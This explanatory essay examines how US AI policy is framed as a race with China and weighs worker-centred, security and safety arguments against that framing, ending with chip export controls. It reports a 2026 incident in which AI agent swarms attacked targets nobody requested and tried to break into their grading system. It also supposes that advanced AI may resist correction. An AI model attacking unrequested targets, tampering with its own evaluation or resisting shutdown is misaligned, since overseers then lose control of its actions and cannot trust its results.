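# The AI race with China in US policy, and the case for development centred on workers and human dignity

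## What does it mean to call AI a race with China?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of policy on artificial intelligence (AI), opens with "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the three officials who signed its introduction, write that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and that America must win this race as it won the space race. The introduction does not name China, which appears later in passages on the electricity grid, censorship in Chinese models and international standards bodies. But Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, wrote on the day of release, 23 July, that the policy aimed at American supremacy "in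 the race with China".

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. Politicians of both parties, officials and company executives use it when they argue about regulation, chip exports, data centres and military spending. Critics on the left and the right answer that the United States should judge AI policy by what it does for working people and human dignity.

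The communication scholar Robert Entman, quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. A framing can consist entirely of true statements, so calling the race a framing does not settle whether it is accurate.

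The Action Plan defines the problem as the possibility that a competitor might take the lead. It identifies mostly domestic causes: "red tape", slow permits, a power supply that has stagnated since the 1970s while China expanded its own, and large organisations that are slow to adopt AI. Its main remedies are to cut rules, build data centres and export American systems. Senator Ted Cruz made the same argument when he announced a 2025 Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In a statement quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Someone who started from another problem, such as the loss of entry-level jobs or the risk of an accident with a powerful model, would find other causes in the same facts and propose other remedies.

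The White House also applied its remedy to the states. It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and told the Federal Communications Commission to check whether state rules obstruct the commission's duties. Neither step amounts to preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, though the commission's review could be a step toward it. In the same passage, the White House accepts that states may pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

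### Four contests under one word

A race ordinarily has one track and one finish line. American officials use the word for at least four contests, and a country could lead in one of them while trailing in another. (Others cut the subject differently. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* lists five races, among them a "race to the bottom", and rates the American position as much shakier everywhere outside the sprint for the most advanced AI.)

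The contest that most resembles a race is the one to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define AGI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. The most likely route to either is through frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time. Developers need huge amounts of computing power, or compute, to build these models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips.

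*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that explains why it would matter who wins the race. According to this doctrine, AI systems will at some point be able to do most of the work of AI research. Progress will then stop depending on the pace of human researchers, and each generation of systems will speed up the development of the next, so a small lead will widen. The leader could use this capability to develop military technology such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and very large drone swarms. This would give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could neutralise every rival's defences while losing little itself.

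Some people in and around Washington have taken this reasoning to its conclusion. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in an influential essay that year that the survival of the free world would be at stake.

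So the AGI contest has a finish line only if a lead can become self-reinforcing. The line is the point where that begins, which need not be the day a model passes a test for AGI. If rivals can copy or steal the leader's methods within months, the winner gets little more than a head start. Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, raised another obstacle in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Even a very clever system, he argued, needs data and physical experiments to produce new knowledge, and those take time. People might also disagree about whether the line had been reached. Graylin sets the bar for AGI at the level of the average person. Rendall and colleagues set it much higher, and note that a few experts think AGI has already arrived. The Action Plan never uses the term, although it does aim for America to have the world's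 most powerful systems.

Military use is a separate contest, because a country can build the best models and still be slow to supply them to its armed forces. Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said on his podcast in mid-2025 that the armies of the future would consist of drones and robots (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). The White House wants the military to adopt AI "aggressively" to keep its "global military preeminence", and it asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how far American, competing and hostile security services have adopted AI tools. Preeminence lasts only as long as a country stays ahead, so this contest has no finish line. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that each side may reach its own conclusion about who is stronger.

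Adoption across the economy is even less like a race. The White House wrote that the bottleneck is often the "limited and slow adoption of AI" in large, established organisations, and no longer the supply of models. It gave health care as an example. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers also mainly want this kind of broad use. Adoption does involve some rivalry, since a richer economy can pay for a larger army and faster firms can take customers from slower ones. But a hospital in Ohio loses nothing when a hospital in Sichuan reads its scans more quickly. James Lindsay, who interviewed Graylin for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared AI with electricity and doubted that anyone could be said to have won the electricity race.

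The remaining contest is over whose technology and standards the rest of the world uses. The White House wants to export the "full AI technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American alliance, and warns that those countries will otherwise turn to rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sacks's definition of victory, which is that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". In the White House's announcement of the plan (2025), Rubio spoke of a world that "continues to run on American technology".

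Market share at least provides a way to measure who is ahead. But a contest for market share has no end date, because customers can switch suppliers unless technical standards tie them to one for decades. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, published in the week of the Action Plan, argues that neither side could take the whole market. It argues that differences of language and culture would keep the United States and its allies from moving to Chinese suppliers even if the Chinese systems were better, which makes AI more like social media than like steel or solar panels. That is a judgement about future buyers, and it covers little about countries allied with neither power, where an export programme would mostly be competing for customers.

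These contests call for different policies. Someone worried about AGI has reason to keep advanced chips out of China, while someone worried about market share may want to sell them there. A safety test that delays a frontier model by three months is a serious drawback if months decide who reaches AGI first, but the same test might help in the adoption contest. The White House lists a "complex regulatory landscape" among the reasons sectors such as health care are slow to use AI, but it also lists distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for managing its risks. Anyone who says a rule would "lose the race" should therefore say which contest they mean.

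Many who want America to win also claim that AI from a democracy will carry better values than AI from a one-party state. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) places a moral contest beneath the military and economic one. This moral claim gives a reason to care who wins any of the four contests, but it does not supply a finish line for those that lack one.

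### From China's 2017 plan to the Action Plan

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, according to an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. The article openly criticises the race story, and its author co-wrote a paper on how technology companies have promoted it, but the sequence of events does not depend on that criticism.

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The council wanted China to keep pace with the advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage".

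An American official could fairly read that as a declaration of intent. Yet the council also conceded that China lagged behind developed countries in areas including core algorithms and high-end chips, and it focused much of the plan on uses in factories, medical care, pensions and city management, as well as national defence. The plan's goal was leadership across a whole field of technology by a certain date, and it contains no single breakthrough that would end the competition.

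The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, gave the American reply in its 2021 final report. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Congress and the president that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade, and wrote that America "must win the AI competition" that was intensifying its rivalry with China. They were also willing to "race together with partners" towards goals such as new vaccines.

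The commission's remedies look very different from those of 2025. NSCAI's *Final Report* called for non-defence spending on AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and for enough public money in chip-making to stay two generations ahead of China. Schmidt and Work expected federal spending in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The commissioners treated testing as part of competing because, they reasoned, commanders would not adopt unreliable AI systems and the public would not support them. They also wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", rejecting a comparison that the Trump administration later embraced.

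President Biden's administration shifted the emphasis to holding China back, above all through the controls on advanced chips it imposed in October 2022. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, senior officials grew more worried that AGI might come soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it. The administration often talked about safety and fairness in public, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (18 January 2025) recalled that "every background conversation" with Biden's top team came back to China. The officials also raised misinformation and job losses, but implied that staying ahead mattered most.

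This is two columnists' summary of what unnamed people said, so it is better evidence of how officials talked than of how they made any one decision. On the record, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke of an AI arms race that either China or America would win, but he also said Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI. The columnists expected no single winner, because they thought each side would soon match or steal the other's advances.

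Two days after that column appeared, Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which, according to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that, according to the Atlantic Council, matched or beat some American models at lower cost and apparently without the most advanced chips. Sacks then argued that R1 showed how close the race was, and that Trump had been right to scrap an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". Given the timing, R1 is unlikely to have caused the repeal, but it provided a strong justification afterwards because a Chinese rival at the frontier was no longer hypothetical.

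Deregulation now became the main answer to the Chinese challenge. Trump signed a new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January, and Vice President Vance warned against "onerous regulation" at a summit in Paris in February. The Action Plan, which followed in July, did not leave everything to the market. It kept export controls and called for research into how to understand and control AI models. Trump has not softened his language since. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

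From 2021 to 2025, the stated problem hardly changed, but the preferred remedy shifted from public investment to chip controls, and then to deregulation and exports. The belief that China might overtake the United States cannot alone explain all three remedies. A policymaker who cites the race to argue for lighter regulation must also assume that rules slow American developers enough to matter in whichever contest is at stake.

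### A different standard

Human-centred development means judging AI policy by its effects on people's work, welfare and dignity before national rank or speed. Dignity here means the worth that every person has regardless of economic output. Pro-worker AI, a related idea, makes workers' skills more valuable or creates new tasks for them, rather than only replacing them. The Trump White House also calls its agenda "worker-first", says that AI will complement Americans' work rather than replace it, and proposes retraining money and a research hub on AI and jobs at the Department of Labor. But in its Action Plan, workers gain because America wins, and government helps them adjust to whatever technology the race produces. On the human-centred view, the effect on workers comes first, and a national lead is worth having only so far as it serves them. This view has never belonged to one party. In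 January 2025 Axios described Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, as a "fairly lonely voice" on the right for attacking AI as a destroyer of his own voters' jobs. Supporters of either standard can back better training for electricians, but the two standards conflict over measures that would protect workers and might also slow American developers down.

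## Does US security depend on building the most powerful AI first?

The security case for reaching AGI or superintelligence before China rests on three premises:

1. The first country to own sufficiently powerful AI may gain a lasting advantage over all others.
2. China's government would misuse that advantage, at home and abroad.
3. Restraint in the United States slows only the United States, because China will carry on regardless.

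Anyone who accepts all three has a good reason to want American developers to go as fast as they can. But the argument also needs a premise that its supporters often leave unstated. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect superintelligence to give its first owner dominance also assume that the owner will be able to control it. Without that control, a country would gain nothing by building it first.

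### Who has made the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* follows the reasoning of the dominance doctrine. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that a lead of a few months could then be decisive, even against a nuclear power. Amadori and colleagues also quote the less warlike final part of his plan, in which America, once it was clearly going to win, would offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

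That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which had been a secret effort that the government paid for and directed. The comparison therefore suggested a much larger role for the state than the deregulation of 2025 gave it.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked readers of his *Policy on the AI Exponential* to imagine a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on weapons research. A country three years behind, he wrote, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making machines with each other and deny them to adversaries, agree on common safety standards, defend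 each other with AI and reject its use for repression. Less natural partners could join later if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would.

In the same essay, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the largest American models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. He accepts that AI may bring lasting dominance and that China would abuse it, but he doesn't conclude that rules at home should be light.

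Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would ease that pressure and give Washington more influence in safety talks with Beijing.

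Critics such as Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, have reversed this argument. In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, he wrote that Anthropic wants the United States to set up a strict safety regime first and then use it as the basis for bargaining with China. The paper argues that a large lead makes safety rules easier to adopt, not that the rules create the lead. The National Security Commission on AI came closer to that second idea in 2021, when it reasoned that commanders would not adopt systems they could not trust. Leamer's complaint about Anthropic's motives is harder to dismiss. The company sells closed frontier models, and it would benefit commercially from policies that hold back Chinese competitors and from rules that smaller American competitors would struggle to meet.

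### Would the advantage last, and would China misuse it?

A lead in AI gives a country a lasting advantage only if the lead persists and the country can turn it into power.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that leads in AI last. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure comes from a Stanford index published in 2025, which is old for this field. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. It blamed the narrow gap on smuggled chips, data centres outside China and "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If Anthropic is right about the causes, policy could widen the lead, but a lead that rivals can shrink by copying is not yet self-reinforcing.

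Those who expect dominance reply that past gaps are a poor guide, because a lead starts to compound only when AI does the research. This has begun to happen. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. It is uncertain whether this will widen the gap, since a developer a few months behind can automate its research too.

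Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether the country leading in AI could quickly turn its models into power. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also thinks China is worse than the United States at adopting technology, noting that its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. His doubts about how soon transformative AI will arrive look weaker after the speed-up of 2026, but his evidence that organisations change slowly does not depend on them.

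Nuclear weapons pose another obstacle to dominance. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that a state could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and compare such speculation to gorillas wondering how humans might beat them. The premise is only that the first owner *may* gain a lasting advantage, and nobody has ruled that out. But the evidence does not support treating such an advantage as the default outcome and setting every other risk aside.

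Anthropic has solid evidence of current misuse. Security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. The company reasons that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out repression, and that AI could remove this limit. It also worries that Chinese labs are careless about safety. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when they used a common technique to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

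Ding accepts that AI surveillance is a real concern but thinks it is a big leap to conclude that repression would become entrenched around the world if China kept pace in AI. He compares that conclusion to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator inside the United States. Amodei shares this worry and would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Even someone sure that Beijing would abuse a decisive advantage still has to ask what would stop an American government or company from doing the same.

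### A model of a race with a safety trade-off

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If it is 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance that all goes well and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

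A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the result is safe, and if enmity is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can accept defeat, which gives it an 80 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or 0.40 on average. The follower can instead win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, which gives it almost a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 1, or almost 0.50 on average. It cuts its safety because that average is higher.

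The leader anticipates this and has to be less careful. If it chooses a safety level of 0.6, accepting defeat is worth 0.30 to the follower. To win, the follower would have to lower its own safety level to just below 0.3, which is worth slightly less, so it no longer gains by cutting safety. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster.

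In general, if the lead is *d*, enmity is *e* and the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*) by accepting defeat and just under *s* − *d* by undercutting. The leader is secure as long as *s* is no greater than *d*/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

| Lead | Enmity | Highest safety level the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
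| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Knowing more about the competition can also raise the risk. Suppose each team's capability is set by chance between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50 percent. If each team learns only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that number. A team with capability 1 still chooses 0.5, but every other team chooses a lower level, and the average risk rises to about 67 percent. When both teams know both capabilities, the average risk is again about 67 percent, but a near tie is almost certain to end in disaster, while a wide lead is much safer.

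The model gives some support to Anthropic's view, because a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. Ding cites the paper to question that view, quoting its finding that extra teams can raise or lower the risk, depending on how much capability matters. But that finding is about the number of teams, not the size of a lead.

In the model, lowering enmity also reduces the risk, and a single policy can affect both enmity and the size of the lead. Suppose chip restrictions and hostile speeches widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, so the world would be in more danger even though the leader was further ahead. Nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing on this scale, so the numbers only illustrate how the two effects can offset each other.

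The model's results depend heavily on the assumptions that the race has one winner, that caution always slows a team down, and that each team judges the danger correctly. A team that wrongly thought disaster impossible would be less careful than the model predicts.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that in a race to superintelligence, the United States would risk losing, provoking a war, and losing control of the technology.

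At most one side can win an AI race, and it may not be America. A government that turns AI into an all-out contest because it fears coming second may suffer more if it loses.

War could start in several ways. Competition would speed up military automation and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker power might hand part of its nuclear launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. If one side believed that AI would soon let the other find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, it might be quick to fire, even if it was wrong.

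The paper is cautious about predicting deliberate preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status is already in dispute.

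These fears stem from what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. The claim that restraint slows only the United States may therefore be wrong. If China is not yet racing towards superintelligence (and Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is), an American sprint could persuade Beijing to start. American restraint might then slow China too, by removing a reason to hurry. The paper presents this response as plausible but does not show that Beijing has reacted this way.

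Loss of control is a danger without precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train AI systems by rewarding certain behaviour, but they cannot be sure what goals the systems learn. A system far more capable than people might pursue an unintended goal and resist correction, because almost any goal is easier for it to reach if nobody switches it off. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

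In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei conceded that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over much of the internet.

Racing increases this danger because it leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Schmidt chaired the commission that told Congress in 2021 that America must win the AI competition, so some supporters of competition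 with China share this worry.

### Does removing rules make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri asks whether deregulation delivers the security its supporters promise. He calls their view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this belief makes sense only if leads last, if rules slow developers down a lot, and if a country that removes its rules ends up safer overall.

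He argues that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty about liability. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, where one review found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small and that rules could encourage cleaner technology, so it is risky to assume that regulation always hurts. But a limit on car exhaust is not much like a test that delays a frontier model, and the environmental studies do not show how much delay an AI rule would cause.

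He is more persuasive on overall safety, because he looks at particular threats. In the near term these are cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. A little later, AI models could help groups with modest resources to make a dangerous virus more virulent, obtain its DNA and spread it. Companies that screen DNA orders and evaluators who test models for such abilities make this harder. If a government drops those measures to develop AI faster, its own citizens face the threat no matter which country builds the best model. Each country that deregulates gives its rivals a reason to do the same, which explains the title.

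This won't persuade someone who thinks a lead of a few months could decide everything, since even a short delay would then be too risky. But it does show that anyone making the security argument has to weigh one threat against another, and that the possibility of China winning doesn't by itself justify removing a rule that guards against a bioweapon.

### Replies from those who would keep racing

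The simplest reply is that if one country stops, its rival may not. Anthropic has made the same point about companies. According to analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, it argues that a lab that pauses alone falls behind and still fails to achieve its wider safety goals. The same could happen to a country that stopped alone.

But some forms of restraint help even if China does nothing. Rendall and colleagues note that no government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share ways to prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Publishing a way to keep AI under control would be similar. The objection is stronger against a unilateral US halt to frontier training, which would be much riskier.

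A slowdown would also be difficult to verify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company on what a meaningful slowdown would require. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had "actually stopped". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement intended to meet these requirements. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to the agreement because the two sides do not trust each other. Even a well-designed verification system might not work forever. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware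 in the long run, which would be much harder for inspectors to monitor than a few giant data centres.

Supporters of racing also say that a lead gives more time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wrote that the leader could "cash in" part of its advantage to do extra safety work at the critical moment. The two-team example above supports this. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes China would neither strike first nor refuse the deal America offered. It also assumes that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that from the Trump administration. A lead makes people safer only if the leader is willing to slow down, which will be very hard for leaders who believe that a few months could decide the fate of the world.

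### The slowdown debate of late 2026

The industry tested this willingness on 11 September 2026, when Amodei published his call to "pace the frontier". He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he said coordinating the pace of progress need not mean giving up the American lead.

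Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that his company would match the commitment, and Elon Musk also agreed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already asked the US government to develop the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify such an arrangement.

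Trump responded on 13 September, telling reporters that America was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that guardrails were possible but "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that Trump also portrayed the campaign as a conspiracy that would benefit China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs to be accountable for what they create but also stressed the need to stay ahead.

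Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed, but his objection does apply to part of Amodei's plan. If companies in democracies slow down before China agrees to anything, they lose some of their lead, which Anthropic estimated in May might be only several months. Amodei was in effect proposing to trade away part of that lead, while Trump, in his reply, treated it as something to protect regardless of what it could be traded for.

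Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described a divided Congress and thought significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Experts cited in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) did not expect a deal at the two leaders' meeting, planned for the following week.

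Chinese commentators saw little difference between the two American camps. In the state-run Global Times, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that both camps wanted to contain China. On the business site Huxiu, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) compared the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the guest's life was in danger. It argued that China could either join and accept testing and monitoring rules modelled on American industry standards, or refuse and be blamed for endangering the world.

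These writers have an interest in presenting American motives in the worst light, but they identify a real problem with the offer. According to the same commentary, Amodei compared a joint speed limit to the US–Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms. The two powers in those talks had roughly comparable arsenals, whereas a slowdown that promises to preserve the American lead would require China to agree to stay behind. A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power has little reason to accept that.

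## Why is the race used as an argument both for and against selling chips to China?

The United States tries to keep China behind by limiting the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy. People who want America to win the race disagree about whether this helps. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee that America must win the global AI race, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, also said that losing was not an option, but he wanted the door to chip sales "slammed shut". Nvidia and its competitor AMD, however, had lobbied that autumn to weaken new limits on sales to China.

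Scott gave a reason for the disagreement in his opening remarks when he said the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). For people who make the economic argument for racing, market share is a large part of what America would win.

### What a country gains by leading the market

Supporters of the economic argument expect AI to drive growth. They want American companies to profit from supplying it, and other countries to use systems that follow American standards and reflect American values. Only some of these gains come at China's expense.

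Growth from using AI mostly does not come at a rival's expense, but a gain in market share always does, because shares add up to 100 percent. Sales can rise even when share falls. If American companies go from 80 percent of a $100 billion market to 60 percent of a $300 billion market, their sales rise from $80 billion to $180 billion. A falling share can still hurt them later. Designing a chip costs about the same however many the company sells, so a rival that wins more customers can spend more on its next design.

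However, chip factories, packaging plants and memory makers have struggled to keep up with demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can often sell other customers the chips it is barred from selling to China, so a ban costs it less than the size of the Chinese market suggests. Each sale to China also leaves fewer chips for American buyers.

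Competition to set standards is partly zero-sum. Programmers have to rework software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on those of Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, so a company that wins customers early can keep them for years. But everyone who uses a common standard benefits from it, whoever set it.

The argument about values is also about who sets the standards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Developers put values into models, for example when they decide which topics a chatbot will refuse to discuss. They can't put values into chips, so a Chinese company can train a censored model on Nvidia's hardware as easily as on Huawei's.

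The White House wants to export an "American technology stack" that includes both chips and models, and a policy that helps one can hurt the other. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his June testimony to the same Senate committee, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank where he is a senior fellow, argued that selling as many chips as possible to China could weaken America's position overall. He expects Chinese firms to use the chips to train better models and build stronger cloud services, then sell AI infrastructure to other countries. American chips would gain market share while American models and cloud services lost it.

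### Two goals, two chip policies

Someone who wants America to reach AGI first will see chips as a chokepoint and want to stop selling them to China, which needs them, cannot easily make its own and can get them from only a few suppliers. Developers need compute to train larger models and run more experiments. Feith concedes that China has excellent engineers and plenty of energy, but he expects compute to be decisive. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that selling China cutting-edge chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race.

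David Sacks has defined victory as the world running on American technology, and anyone who shares that goal has a reason to keep selling chips to China. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write software for them, and their money goes to Nvidia instead of Huawei. If Washington blocks these sales, Huawei loses its strongest competitor at home and can use the income from that market to improve its chips until they are good enough to sell abroad. Nvidia and Sacks have both used this argument to defend sales of less advanced chips.

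A chip too weak to help Chinese labs is also too weak to win customers from Huawei. To keep Chinese developers on American hardware, Nvidia has to offer them something clearly better than they can buy at home, and Feith wants to withhold that extra performance. The Trump administration has mostly looked for a middle course, selling chips that are behind the American frontier but ahead of Huawei's. The further Huawei falls behind, the more each of those chips adds to what China could do alone.

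### Changes in the rules since 2022

The Biden administration's controls of October 2022 required companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department before sending certain advanced chips to China. Less powerful chips needed no licence, so Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed within the limits. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that American firms may not supply with controlled goods without a licence.

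The United States also restricts sales of the machines that make chips, which requires other countries' cooperation. Since 2019 it has worked with the Netherlands to keep China from getting the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits. Feith considers this the clearest success of export controls so far.

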